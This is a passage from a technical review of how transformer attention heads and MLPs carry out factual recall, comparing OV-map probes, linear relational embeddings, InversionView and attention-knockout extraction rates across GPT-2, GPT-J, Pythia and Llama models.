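L22H17 gives "basketball" for Michael Jordan but no sport for David Beckham, so it looks like a basketball head rather than a general sport head. For Federer it gives tennis words such as "court" and "serve", though not "tennis". L17H2 is broader, giving both "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum and both "USA" and "Chicago" for Jordan, so something else in the model must determine whether the answer should be a country or a city.

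The category of L21H9 is harder to name. The head returns the right sport for all three athletes, but for the Colosseum it returns "fight" and, with lower confidence, "boxing". Both words fit a gladiators' arena, though neither is needed to answer a prompt about the Colosseum's country.

Some of the readings are wrong. L16H12 ranks Sweden above Denmark for Niels Bohr, who was Danish. L17H17, one of the heads left out of the table, gives "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan. It seems to respond to the country that shares his surname, which shows that an enriched representation can still carry a good deal of information about the last token itself.

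The table is good evidence that some heads have readable categories, but weak evidence about how reliable those categories are. Chughtai and colleagues judged the lists by eye for eight famous subjects, and had already picked the heads for their contribution to correct answers. They also concentrated on common words such as sports and countries, because heads with several functions generally write common attributes more strongly than rare ones. A head could therefore handle an obscure attribute that never reaches the top of such a list.

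The dashes also depend on the choice of normalisation scale $\sigma$. Each percentage comes from a softmax, so it changes with $\sigma$ even though the order of the tokens doesn't. Chughtai and colleagues' printed formula applies the final normalisation to the head's output. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of questions with several correct answers, decodes whole attention layers and takes the scale from the final residual stream, so that all components share one scale. A head's output is usually much shorter than the full residual stream, so dividing it by its own size would inflate its percentages. A dash therefore doesn't mean zero, and the same head could gain or lose entries under the other convention.

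Setting the attention weight to 1 also needs justification. Chughtai and colleagues argue that it is principled for these heads because they always attend to the subject. Their attention measurements support this for L22H17 on prompts about Michael Jordan, whatever the relation, but the same head attends less to athletes from other sports. For Beckham, the head would write little even with an attention weight of 1, and it also attends to him less. Other heads in the table also attend to the subject more on some prompts than on others, so the lists show what a head would write if it attended fully to the subject, not how much it adds to a particular answer.

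### One head as a sport classifier

Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured this kind of reading in a series of posts from December 2023, again in Pythia-2.8B. The team used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then asked for another athlete's sport. The team chose golf so that the example would not favour any of the three answers.

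They built the probe from L16H20, the head that came first in their path-patching test. Its score for a sport $t$ is

$$\text{score}_t(x) = (x - \bar{x})\,W_V W_O\,w_t$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at the last token of the athlete's name, $\bar{x}$ is the average of that vector, and $t$ is one of "baseball", "basketball" and "football". The predicted sport is the one with the highest score. Subtracting the average removes any fixed preference for one sport. It means that the probe needs some example vectors, though it still needs no labels.

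This one matrix replaced everything the model does after the athlete's name has reached layer 16. Accuracy fell from 100 to 98 per cent, with about 30 athletes misclassified. Part of the loss occurs because the probe always reads the last token of the name, while L16H20 attends to an earlier token for some athletes. This may be because the earlier part of the name is enough to identify them.

The figure of 100 per cent is a product of the selection. The team started with several thousand athletes and kept those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. The result says nothing about athletes whom the model doesn't know, and some of the selected answers could be lucky guesses, as the team points out. (They set the threshold at 50 per cent to reduce that problem.)

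The task is also easier than recall, because the probe only has to rank the right word above two others, while the model has to rank it above about 50,000. Random guessing would be right a third of the time if the sports were equally common. A head that promoted sports in general, and the right one slightly more, could score 98 per cent here without ever having "basketball" as its top token. The table above suggests that L16H20 does better than that for Michael Jordan, but the accuracy figure doesn't test this. The result also covers only one relation, so it doesn't show whether a single head would be enough for employers or birthplaces.

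The team chose to measure accuracy because they expected later heads to amplify the signal from L16H20 without changing which sport scores highest. The 98 per cent figure is therefore an accuracy, not the share of the "basketball" logit that this head supplies.

The golf example might have primed the model to represent the next name in terms of sport, so the team also applied the probe to prompts that contained only the athlete's name. Accuracy dropped only slightly, so most of the information is there without any mention of sport.

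The same posts also found that L22H17 was consistently important only for basketball players and some baseball players, which fits its entries for Jordan and Beckham in the table. They found that L16H20 also attends from the last name token to that same token, and so writes the sport back into the subject's own residual stream. A large part of what L21H9 contributes comes from reading that output five layers later. When both heads return "basketball" for Jordan, the second result therefore partly repeats the first. The same could happen with any late head, because its input already includes the output of earlier heads.

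For much of the project, the team trained a logistic regression on the residual stream, which was faster. They came to prefer the probe from the weights because it is harder to overfit, has a clear meaning in terms of the model's components and leaves all the labelled data free for testing. They also describe a shortcut, which is to try every head's OV map and keep the most accurate one. With enough heads, one can score well by chance, so the shortcut needs a held-out set of subjects. It can also mislead when the question is about the input token, because many heads copy whatever token they attend to. Such a head makes an excellent probe for that token even if it has no role in the task.

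### Comparison with a linear map for a whole relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found linear maps from subjects to answers without analyzing individual heads. They treated everything between the subject representation and the output as one function $F$, which takes the subject's vector $x$ at some middle layer and returns the final vector at the last position. The model predicts the answer from that final vector.

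To approximate $F$, they take eight subjects of one relation, such as people and the instruments they play. For each they compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how a small change in $x$ changes the output. Averaging the eight matrices gives $J_r$. For each subject they also multiply $x$ by that subject's own Jacobian and subtract the result from $F(x)$, and the average of these eight remainders is a constant $b_r$. The map for the relation is then

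$$\mathrm{LRE}_r(x) = \beta\,x J_r + b_r$$

The initials stand for linear relational embedding. The factor $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for the fact that the Jacobian underestimates how far the output moves. (Hernandez and colleagues write vectors as columns, so their product runs the other way.)

The map is faithful on a new subject if its top token matches the model's. Across 47 relations in GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60 per cent for almost half. Applying the map to the subject's embedding gave far lower faithfulness, which shows how much enrichment matters. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method exceeded 6 per cent faithfulness, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies.

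#### How the two maps are related

Chughtai and colleagues describe head OV circuits as linear decoding maps that they found "in the wild". The formula for a head's output makes the connection more exact. Leaving normalisation aside, the Jacobian splits into

$$J_r = \sum_h \alpha_h\,W_V^h W_O^h \;+\; \text{all other paths}$$

Each head above the chosen layer contributes one term to the sum through its OV matrix, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight on the subject's last token. The other paths include later layers that change the subject's vector before a head reads it, heads that pass information through the relation tokens, MLPs at the final position, and changes in the attention weights themselves.

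*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single head can, in principle, extract a fact on its own. The proof constructs a model with no MLPs in which each head's value matrix picks out the attribute for one relation, and the head attends to the subject only when the prompt names that relation. In such a model, a head's OV map would be a perfect probe for its relation. L17H2 is less specialized, since it returns countries and cities together.

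Suppose that a head's OV probe and the relation map both give "Italy" for the Colosseum, and agree on most other landmarks. This would show that the subject's vector contains the country in a form that a linear map can read, but not that the model uses this head. The OV probe sets the attention weight to 1, so the agreement would be just as strong if the head never attended to landmarks and $\alpha_h$ were zero. To test whether the model uses the head, one could block the head's path, recompute the Jacobian and see whether the new map still works.

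Disagreement is also hard to interpret. L22H17 would not match a good map for sports on any footballer, because it has no output for them, but it can still contribute to the model's answers for basketball players. This also suggests one reason a single linear map might fail to capture a relation. Each head is linear once its attention weight is fixed, but if different heads attend to different subjects, their combination isn't linear.

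Hernandez and colleagues have causal evidence that the model uses the information in the subject's vector, but their evidence doesn't identify which heads carry it. They invert the map to find a change to the vector that should turn Miles Davis's "trumpet" into "guitar", for example, then make the change and check the model's new answer. When they tuned the method for the success of these edits, success and faithfulness correlated at 0.84 across relations. The correlation was much weaker when they tuned it for faithfulness.

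#### What each part of the relation map contributes

More recent work makes agreement between the two kinds of map look less surprising. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5 per cent for countries' capitals and 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. They then used Jacobians on the neutral prompt "… is known for" to build a reading that uses no information about the relation. Across 28 relations, the higher this reading ranked the model's answer, the higher faithfulness tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models, including Gemma 2 9B and two Qwen models.

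A relation map works best when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent, and an OV probe should also recover such answers easily. The two methods could agree on capitals because of this prominence alone, so their agreement on less prominent attributes would be more informative about the head.

Rohweder and colleagues also combined the constant from the capital map with the subject term from the largest-city map, and tested this hybrid on 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city. The hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 of them, as many as the original capital map. The constant alone gave none, and the constant with the neutral reading as the subject term gave 7. The sample is small and the original map was right only about half the time, but the pattern is clear enough to conclude that the constant carries the relation and the subject term carries the country.

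An OV map corresponds only to the subject term, not to the constant. This fits the limit on a single head in prompts where the relation comes last, since the vector at the subject can't yet depend on the question. The OV map is most comparable to the full linear map for relations that don't need the constant. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-J and Llama-7B, the averaged Jacobian alone works nearly as well as the full map for relations between word forms. Hernandez and colleagues found that their maps for factual and other relations needed both the Jacobian and the constant.

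Two problems with the data can make either method look better or worse than it is. The first is that both methods score only the first token of an answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked where people had studied, the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, and two maps can agree on that word even if neither contains anything about the person. The second problem comes from the subjects' names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the neutral reading returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. L17H17's "Jordan" for Michael Jordan may be a similar case, in which the last part of the name outweighs the rest.

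### Output-value maps in Llama and Qwen

Researchers have also applied OV maps to real representations in newer models, though for purposes other than reading one fact from one head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of an earlier word instead of its exact tokens and are important for tasks such as translating single words. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) adds up the OV matrices of 80 of these heads in Llama-2-7B and applies the sum to the model's representations of words.

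They test the summed matrix with analogies. They run the model on "She travelled to Athens" and multiply the vector at the last token by the matrix. They do the same for Greece, China and Beijing, then check whether Athens − Greece + China is closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. Multiplying by the matrix raised accuracy from 47 to 80 per cent. The choice of heads matters, because summing the matrices of all the heads in the model worked less well on tasks about meaning.

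This is evidence that OV maps in a Llama model can separate what a word means from the rest of its vector. It doesn't show that they extract facts, because the test doesn't use the unembedding or check whether "Athens" by itself yields "Greece". The test only requires "Beijing" to be the nearest of a limited set of candidates, all transformed by the same matrix.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) use a calculation closer to the one in Pythia. For three Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B (1 to 8 billion parameters), they compute what each head writes from the subject's last token to the position just before the answer, using the real attention weights instead of setting them to 1. But they train a probe on these outputs to identify the relation, such as "child of", rather than the attribute.

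The probe had five training examples of each of five relations and identified the right relation about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Using each head's whole output, from all positions, raised this to about 90 per cent. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from tokens other than the subject's last one, even though the prompts included the surrounding text, with blanks for the names, before the subject.

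## Whether a head moves the subject's name or its attribute

The attention pattern alone doesn't show what a head moves from the subject. If a head at the final position attends strongly to "Colosseum", it may copy the name, and a later MLP then has to turn "Colosseum" into "Italy". Or the head may write "Italy" itself, which Geva and colleagues call extraction. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) draws a similar distinction between retrieving a name already in the prompt and recalling an attribute from the model's parameters.

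Copying and extraction predict different results on three tests.

| Test | The head copies the name | The head writes the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Project the head's output into the vocabulary | "Colosseum", or a piece of it, ranks high | "Italy" ranks high |
| Examine the MLPs after the head | They must convert the name into the answer | They need only strengthen the answer or remove competitors |
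| Swap in another Italian monument, such as the Trevi Fountain | The head's output changes | The head's output stays much the same |

The first two tests can give mixed results, because a head can write both words at once and an MLP can amplify an answer as well as produce one. The swap gives clearer results, but it needs a relation in which several subjects share an answer. Countries don't share capitals, so the swap can't be used for the country-capital relation, one of those that researchers study most.

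*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a swap to test heads in Pythia models on a task with repeated names. When the value a head reads at a name's position is replaced with the value for a different name, the head's contribution shifts to the new name. This shows that the head carries the name and doesn't merely track repetition. A test for extraction would instead swap in a different subject with the same attribute and check whether the head still contributes to "Italy".

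### Name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, make the case for copying. They combined 15 countries with 15 wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", and ran the resulting 225 prompts through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They used path patching to replace each head's output with its average over the prompts, which removes the identity of the country. The two heads that mattered most for the capital's logit were L9H8 and L10H0. (Layers count from zero, so the last is layer 11.)

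L9H8 and L10H0 both attend mainly to the country. For each head, Lv and colleagues compared the attention from the final position to the country with the dot product of the head's output and the country's unembedding column. The correlation was 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0, and they concluded that both heads move the country's name to the final position.

These correlations show that the country's name is part of the head's output, but not that it is the main part. The head's output from the country is a vector multiplied by the attention weight, so its dot product with *any* token that the vector promotes will rise with attention. A head that wrote "Paris" twice as strongly as "France" could still show a high correlation for "France".

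L9H8 also writes capitals. When Lv and colleagues applied its OV matrix to the country's layer 9 representation, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. The matrix produced some capitals even from a country's plain embedding, so part of the mapping is in the head's weights. L10H0 has no such mapping. It is active on many tasks, and Lv and colleagues describe it as amplifying answers that are already prominent.

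They borrow their terms for these operations from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who compare recall to calling a function, get_capital(X). Moving "France" to the final position is "argument passing", and turning it into "Paris" is "function application". L9H8 does some of the function application as well as the argument passing, so they say it performs "partial function application".

#### What the later MLPs add

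Lv and colleagues give most of the function application to MLP10, the MLP in layer 10. When they projected the final position's residual stream into the vocabulary, the country was still ahead of the capital after the attention heads of layer 10, and the capital was ahead after the MLP. To find out how this happens, they approximated each MLP's output by a linear regression on the outputs of the heads in its layer:

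$$m^{\ell} \approx b^{\ell} + \sum_{h} w^{\ell,h}\,a^{\ell,h} + w^{\ell,r}\,x^{\ell-1}$$

Here $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ at the final position, $x^{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering the layer, each $w$ is a single number and $b^{\ell}$ is a constant vector. The MLP amplifies a head's output if its $w$ is positive and partly erases it if $w$ is negative. In layer 9, L9H8 has the highest coefficient, at 0.08, while most of the other heads have negative ones, down to −0.64. Lv and colleagues take this to mean that MLP9 makes the country stand out, though the boost to L9H8 is small and most of the effect must come from weakening other heads.

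In layer 10, the shift from the country to its capital comes from the constant, $b^{10}$. Within the plane spanned by the unembedding columns of the country and its capital, $b^{10}$ has a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from the country to the capital. Adding it to the residual stream lowers the logit of "France" relative to that of "Paris".

But $b^{10}$ is the same for every prompt, so it can't pair France with Paris and Egypt with Cairo. It can only promote capitals over countries in general. The information about *which* capital must already be in the residual stream, or come from something the regression leaves out. Lv and colleagues' figures support the first explanation. Just before MLP10, the residual stream has a cosine similarity of 0.213 with the country's column and 0.197 with the capital's, so a general push towards capitals could decide a close contest. When they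 replaced the MLP outputs in each layer with the regression's estimates, the capital's average logit hardly changed, with the two versions of the model giving 13.08 and 13.15.

The right capital could have reached the residual stream through L9H8's partial mapping or as a side effect of copying the country's name. If the unembedding column for "France" is closer to that of "Paris" than to that of "Cairo", writing "France" also raises "Paris" more than "Cairo", and a general shift from countries to capitals then produces the answer. In that case, no late component would need to look up the fact. The published measurements don't distinguish between these two routes.

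Unlike extraction, copying also raises the probability of a wrong answer, the country's name. Lv and colleagues found two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that mainly reduce that probability.

#### Other prompts and models

In the main prompts, "capital" comes before the country. Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with the order reversed, as in "France's capital is". Heads L9H8 and L10H0 remained important, and the cosine for the constant in layer 10 was 0.944, but the country's probability at layer 9 fell from as much as 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

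On prompts about products and their developers, such as iPhone and Apple, L10H0 still copied the subject's name but L9H8 was inactive. The regression constant in layer 8 had a cosine similarity of 0.635 with the direction from the product to the developer.

In OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, Lv and colleagues also found heads that pass the subject's name. In Llama-2-7B, the constants for MLPs 19 and 22 had cosines of 0.88 and 0.77 with the direction from country to capital. But in OPT-1.3B, on a prompt about England, the constant for MLP20 had a cosine of only 0.1 with the direction from "England" to "London", and 0.778 with the direction from "England" to "not". This MLP seems to have moved the prediction towards a safe continuation ("the capital of England is not…") instead of applying a function from country to capital.

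### Finding inputs that produce the same head output

Vocabulary projection only shows single tokens, so it could miss information such as "this subject is Czech". Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, use a method that needs no projection. They take the output $z$ of a head on one prompt and look for other inputs that give nearly the same output:

$$B(z) = \{\,x : D(f(x), z) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

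Here $f(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$, $D$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. The output carries the information that the inputs in this set have in common. If a head moves only the attribute "Italian", the set for the Colosseum should contain other Italian subjects, but if it copies the name, the set should contain only inputs with "Colosseum" in them.

Nobody can check every possible sentence, so Huang and colleagues trained a second language model, the decoder, to generate candidate inputs from a head's output. They ran each candidate through the original model and measured the distance. They studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using the 25 heads in layers 24 to 47 that contributed most often on about 1,000 prompts the model answers correctly. They examined these heads on 200 of the prompts.

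Five of the heads almost always carried information about the subject when they were active. Six carried the relation instead, and most of the others varied from prompt to prompt. The information about the subject was usually its most important attribute, which Huang and colleagues call the "main" attribute, whether or not it answered the prompt. On a prompt about who owned a product, for example, one head's output encoded that the product was related to audio. On another prompt, the encoded information was "soccer", the right answer, but the closest match in the set came from a sentence about which language someone speaks. This suggests the head would have written "soccer" for either question.

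Most heads did not specialize in one category of attribute. The main exception was head 31.0 (head 0 in layer 31), which usually carried the subject's language or nationality. Different heads could also carry different attributes of the same subject. For Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist, one head carried his profession and another carried his language or nationality.

Some outputs only copied the subject's name. Head 29.9's output carried "related to the Czech Republic" on one prompt and "Nokia" on another, so the same head can extract an attribute of one subject and copy the name of another.

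The clearest contrast involves York University, which is in Canada. One head's set included the University of York, in England, and other names containing "York" or "University", so this head carried the words in the name. Another head's set contained Canadian subjects and excluded the University of York, so it carried the location. However, this second set also included "U of York", which correctly predicted a mistake by the whole model. When Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-2 XL with "U of York is located in", its most likely continuations included "Toronto" and "Canada" but not "England".

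#### How much the threshold hides

Huang and colleagues measured distance as one minus the cosine similarity and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25. At a stricter 0.1, which they had used in a smaller model, the decoder often produced too few varied examples. The looser threshold leaves room for a good deal of copying. Suppose that a head's outputs for two Czech subjects share a part $a$, and each also has a part specific to its own name, of length $|n|$. If these parts are all perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the outputs is

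$$\frac{|a|^2}{|a|^2 + |n|^2}$$

This is at least 0.75 if $|n|^2$ is at most a quarter of the total. The name could be up to half as long as the output, and the two subjects would still be in the same set. A later MLP could use the name even though InversionView shows only "Czech". So the method can show that an attribute dominates a head's output, but not that the name is absent.

Finding only one name in a set is even weaker evidence. The head may have copied the name, or the decoder may have failed to generate the other subjects that belong there. On average, only 36 per cent of the decoder's samples met the distance threshold. Huang and colleagues call these results preliminary and did not intervene on the 25 heads to test whether the information affected the model's answers.

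### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts conflict less than their descriptions suggest, partly because every subject in Lv and colleagues' main experiment is a country. For France, the name and the nationality are nearly the same word. If head 31.0 carries nationality, it would probably write something like "France" or "French" for France, and on Lv and colleagues' measure it would look like a head that copies names. L9H8 might likewise be a head for facts about countries, including their names. Prompts about landmarks could test this. If L9H8 wrote "France" after attending to the Eiffel Tower, it would be extracting an attribute rather than copying the subject's name.

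This can't explain everything, since L10H0 also copies the names of products, and Huang and colleagues found plain copies such as "Nokia". Both studies found both copying and extraction. Which is more common may depend on the size of the model, the relation or the choice of heads. Neither group studied factual recall in the other's model, so their results can't separate these factors.

A head can also look like two kinds when it is scored from its weights. Elhelo and Geva count a token as copied only if it ranks at or very near the top of its own row, a stricter cut-off than the one they use for capitals. A head could therefore count as a capital head even if its highest-ranked token were the country itself.

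In theory, a transformer can use either design. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that one attention layer followed by one MLP can answer every query in a synthetic recall task if either part has enough parameters. The number needed is roughly proportional to the number of facts. The model can store the facts in the value matrices, which amounts to extraction, or in the MLP, and more capacity in one can make up for less in the other.

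*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) fixes the value and output matrices to the identity, so that attention can only copy vectors and the MLP has to recall the facts. On a synthetic task, the MLP accounted for more than 99 per cent of recall by the paper's measure, which distinguishes facts stored in the MLP from facts memorised in the attention weights. But the model has no residual connections, which GPT-2 and its successors all have. The result shows that attention can copy the subject's name and leave the MLP to convert it into the attribute, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces this arrangement.

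### Tests in larger models

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions with several answers, such as a country's cities, an artist's songs or an actor's films. It projected the attention output from the subject's tokens to logits and found that the subject's own name had the highest logit in the middle layers, well above the answers. Attention gave the answers a small boost around layer 25, but the MLPs promoted them much more strongly. From about layer 28, attention began to suppress the subject's name. This looks like Lv and colleagues' account, in which the name also has to be removed afterwards.

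However, the measure adds up all the heads in a layer, so many copying heads could outweigh a few that extract. It also scores only the first token of each answer. A head could bring information about Ed Sheeran's songs in a form that doesn't promote "Shape", the start of "Shape of You", until an MLP processes it. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject reduced the MLPs' support for the answers, but this would happen whether the heads copy or extract, since either way the MLPs lose what attention had brought. The paper notes that MLPs that recall an answer are hard to separate from MLPs that amplify one already present.

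The most useful result is that, within the same models, attention clearly promoted the answers for a country's cities but did so much less for songs and films. This fits the idea that heads carry a subject's main attributes, because a country's large cities are probably more prominent in its representation than any one song is in an artist's. The difference also suggests that the choice of relation explains part of the disagreement between the GPT-2 studies.

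Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, report what they call retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The outputs of these heads decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of Japan. Other heads write words for the task, such as "cities". When Yang and colleagues strengthened these other heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each one added more to the answer's logit. This is good evidence that attention heads write attributes in a fairly recent open model, on the same relation that Lv and colleagues used to argue for copying. But retrieval heads are defined as heads whose output decodes to the answer, so finding them doesn't show how many other heads carry only "Japan", or how much the MLPs contribute to the answer.

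Recall can also depend on the relation because the model uses different heads, even if each head always carries the same information. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that changing the relation shifts attention to the subject from some heads to others. A head that always writes nationality could then have a large effect on a question about citizenship and a small one on a question about sport.

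Model families may also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the strongest causal effects on recall were in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but in early attention layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Early layers build the subject's representation, so this result doesn't show whether Qwen's later heads copy the subject's name or extract its attribute. But those heads may receive a representation that was built differently, so a division of labour found in GPT-2 needs to be tested again in Qwen.

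## Extraction events and the extraction rate

Tests on single heads show that some heads write attributes, but they don't measure how often attention as a whole writes the answer the model gives. Geva and colleagues measured this by counting extraction events, and this count is their main evidence for the claim that attention extracts the attribute.

### How the count works

Let $p_N$ be the model's output distribution at the final position $N$, and let $a_N^{\ell}$ be the combined output of all the heads in layer $\ell$ at that position. The predicted token and the layer's top token are

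$$t^* = \arg\max_t\; p_N(t),\qquad t'_{\ell} = \arg\max_t\; \big(a_N^{\ell}\,W_U\big)_t$$

Layer $\ell$ has an extraction event when $t'_{\ell} = t^*$. On the Colosseum prompt, a layer has an event if it ranks "Italy" first, but not if it ranks "Italy" second to "Rome". The prediction is a single token, so for Washington the token "Wash" can be enough. The same test works for an MLP, with its output $m_N^{\ell}$ in place of $a_N^{\ell}$.

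Geva and colleagues use "extraction rate" to mean both the share of queries with an extraction event at a given layer, which they plot against depth, and the share with an event in at least one layer. The percentages below are rates in the second sense.

Their *attributes* rate, a different measure that they used to study enrichment, is the share of subject-related words among a vector's top 50 tokens. For GPT-2 XL, the set of related words has about 1,150 tokens per subject, so 50 random tokens would score about 2.3 per cent.

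The attributes rate doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. For Joe Montana, "NFL", "quarterback" and "football" can all count toward it. An extraction event on a prompt about his sport requires "football" to be the top-ranked token in the attention output at the final position, whereas the attributes rate is measured on the vector at his name. A subject can therefore have a high attributes rate on a prompt with no extraction event.

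### Results in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

The queries come from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts. Geva and colleagues randomly sampled prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with an attention event | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Average number of attention layers with an event | 2.15 | 1.9 |
| Queries with an MLP event | 31.3% | 41.0% |
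| Average number of MLP layers with an event | 0.38 | 0.6 |

The averages include queries without any event. Among queries with at least one event, attention ranked the answer first in about 3.2 layers of GPT-2 XL and 2.5 layers of GPT-J. Most of these layers are in the upper part of the model.

Extraction events are clearly more common in attention layers than in MLP layers in both models, but the MLP events are too common to ignore. An MLP might only be repeating an answer that attention had already written. Geva and colleagues report that in GPT-2 XL an attention event came before the MLP event in 17.4 per cent of "these examples", and that another 10.2 per cent had no attention event. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all queries, in which case 78.4 per cent of queries had an attention or MLP event, or only of queries with an MLP event, in which case 71.4 per cent did. Either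 way, the model answered more than a fifth of the queries correctly without any single attention or MLP layer ranking the right answer first.

In GPT-J, each layer's MLP and attention heads read the same input and work in parallel. The MLP therefore can't repeat what attention writes in the same layer, though it can still repeat an answer from an earlier layer.

### Blocking the subject and the other positions

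Geva and colleagues then used attention knockout to stop the final position from attending to chosen positions, and counted attention events again.

| Positions blocked | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| The subject's last token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| The final position | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| The subject's last token and the final position | 32.8% | 40.3% |
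| Everything outside the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything outside the subject except the final position | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and the final position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything except the subject's last token | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| Everything except the final position | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| Everything except the first position | 0% | 0% |

With about 1,200 queries, most of these figures have a sampling error of close to three percentage points either way, so the small differences could easily be due to chance.

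The GPT-2 XL results fit the three-step account quite well. Blocking the subject removes more than half of the events, and so does blocking everything else. Leaving only the subject's last token and the final position preserves 44.4 per cent, more than any other intervention in the table. This is expected if the final position holds the relation and the subject's last token holds the attribute. But 44.4 per cent is well below 68.2 per cent, so even in this model the mechanism also involves other positions.

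GPT-J fits this account less well. Blocking the subject lowers the extraction rate more than blocking any other single group, as the account predicts. But the rate is 34.8 per cent when only the subject's last token and the final position are left unblocked, and 45.6 per cent when the whole subject is left unblocked and the final position is blocked. The earlier subject tokens therefore seem to matter more in GPT-J than the account allows, or blocking them has some side effect.

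Blocking the final position's attention to itself lowers the extraction rate by nearly 30 points in both models. Some heads probably add a contribution from the relation, such as one that favours countries in general, and the correct country ranks first only when the layer's output includes that contribution. The loss of later heads that copy forward an answer already present can't explain the fall, because a query still counts if a single extraction event remains.

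#### Why events survive without the subject

When the subject is blocked, 30.2 per cent of GPT-2 XL queries still have an extraction event. The rate is 32.9 per cent when the final position can attend only to itself, although a token such as "of" can't supply "Italy" on its own. Information from the subject probably reached the final position in layers outside the blocked range. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information can leak in this way. In their other knockout tests, they blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, but they don't state the window for the extraction counts.

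The model can reach the answer by two other routes. Tokens after the subject can attend to it and pass on information from it, so "country" in the Colosseum prompt may already hold something about the monument. The model can also predict some answers from the relation alone, especially when a few answers are very common.

### The first token

Blocking the first position is disruptive in itself, whatever token is there. Geva and colleagues noticed this when they measured the prediction's probability. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent when the first position was also blocked, and by up to 40 per cent when it was not.

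The first position can attend only to itself, so it contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. When it was the only position left visible, both models had almost no extraction events. Its importance must therefore come mostly from the softmax. A head with nothing useful to read often puts most of its weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose such a head gives the first token 0.95 of its weight. If that token is blocked, the weights must still add up to one, so the total weight on the other positions rises twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1. The head's output, which was small, becomes much larger, and this can push the answer out of first place even though no information about the subject has been lost.

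Most rows of the knockout table mix the two effects, because blocking the subject also blocks the first position whenever the prompt opens with the subject. For GPT-J, the intervention in the 34.8 per cent row blocks the first position in almost every prompt, while the one in the 45.6 per cent row leaves it unblocked whenever the subject comes first. The sink could therefore explain why GPT-J fits the account badly, but it would then have to matter much less in GPT-2 XL, where the same two rows differ in the opposite direction. Geva and colleagues repeated their probability test without blocking the first position and found the same overall pattern, but they report no such repeat for the extraction rate. Another control would remove the blocked positions' contributions from each head's output and leave the remaining attention weights unchanged.

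The problem probably extends to newer transformers, because Llama 3 and Mistral behaved broadly like GPT-2 in the knockout tests that Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) report in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. They found a strong first-position effect in GPT-2 but not in Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention.

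### Selecting the answer or passing it on

Geva and colleagues checked whether the attribute already ranked first in the projected subject representation, in which case the heads could just pass it along. Across extraction events, its average rank there was 999.5, compared with 1 in the attention output, so attention promotes the requested attribute over about a thousand other tokens on average.

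An average is a poor guide to the typical case when ranks can run to 50,000. If 98 events in 100 had a rank of 10 and the other two had a rank of 49,500, the average would also be about 1,000. A median would show whether attention usually has to raise the answer that far, but Geva and colleagues give only the average. The check also assumes that the answer came from the subject's last token, while the count of events includes what the heads wrote from all positions. And an attribute ranked far down the list may still be in the subject's vector, because vocabulary projection can miss it.

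Attention also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early stage (the embeddings, or the output of layer 1, 5, 10 or 20), the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. Using early vectors at the other positions had a weaker effect, so the relation tokens seem to be ready much earlier than the subject.

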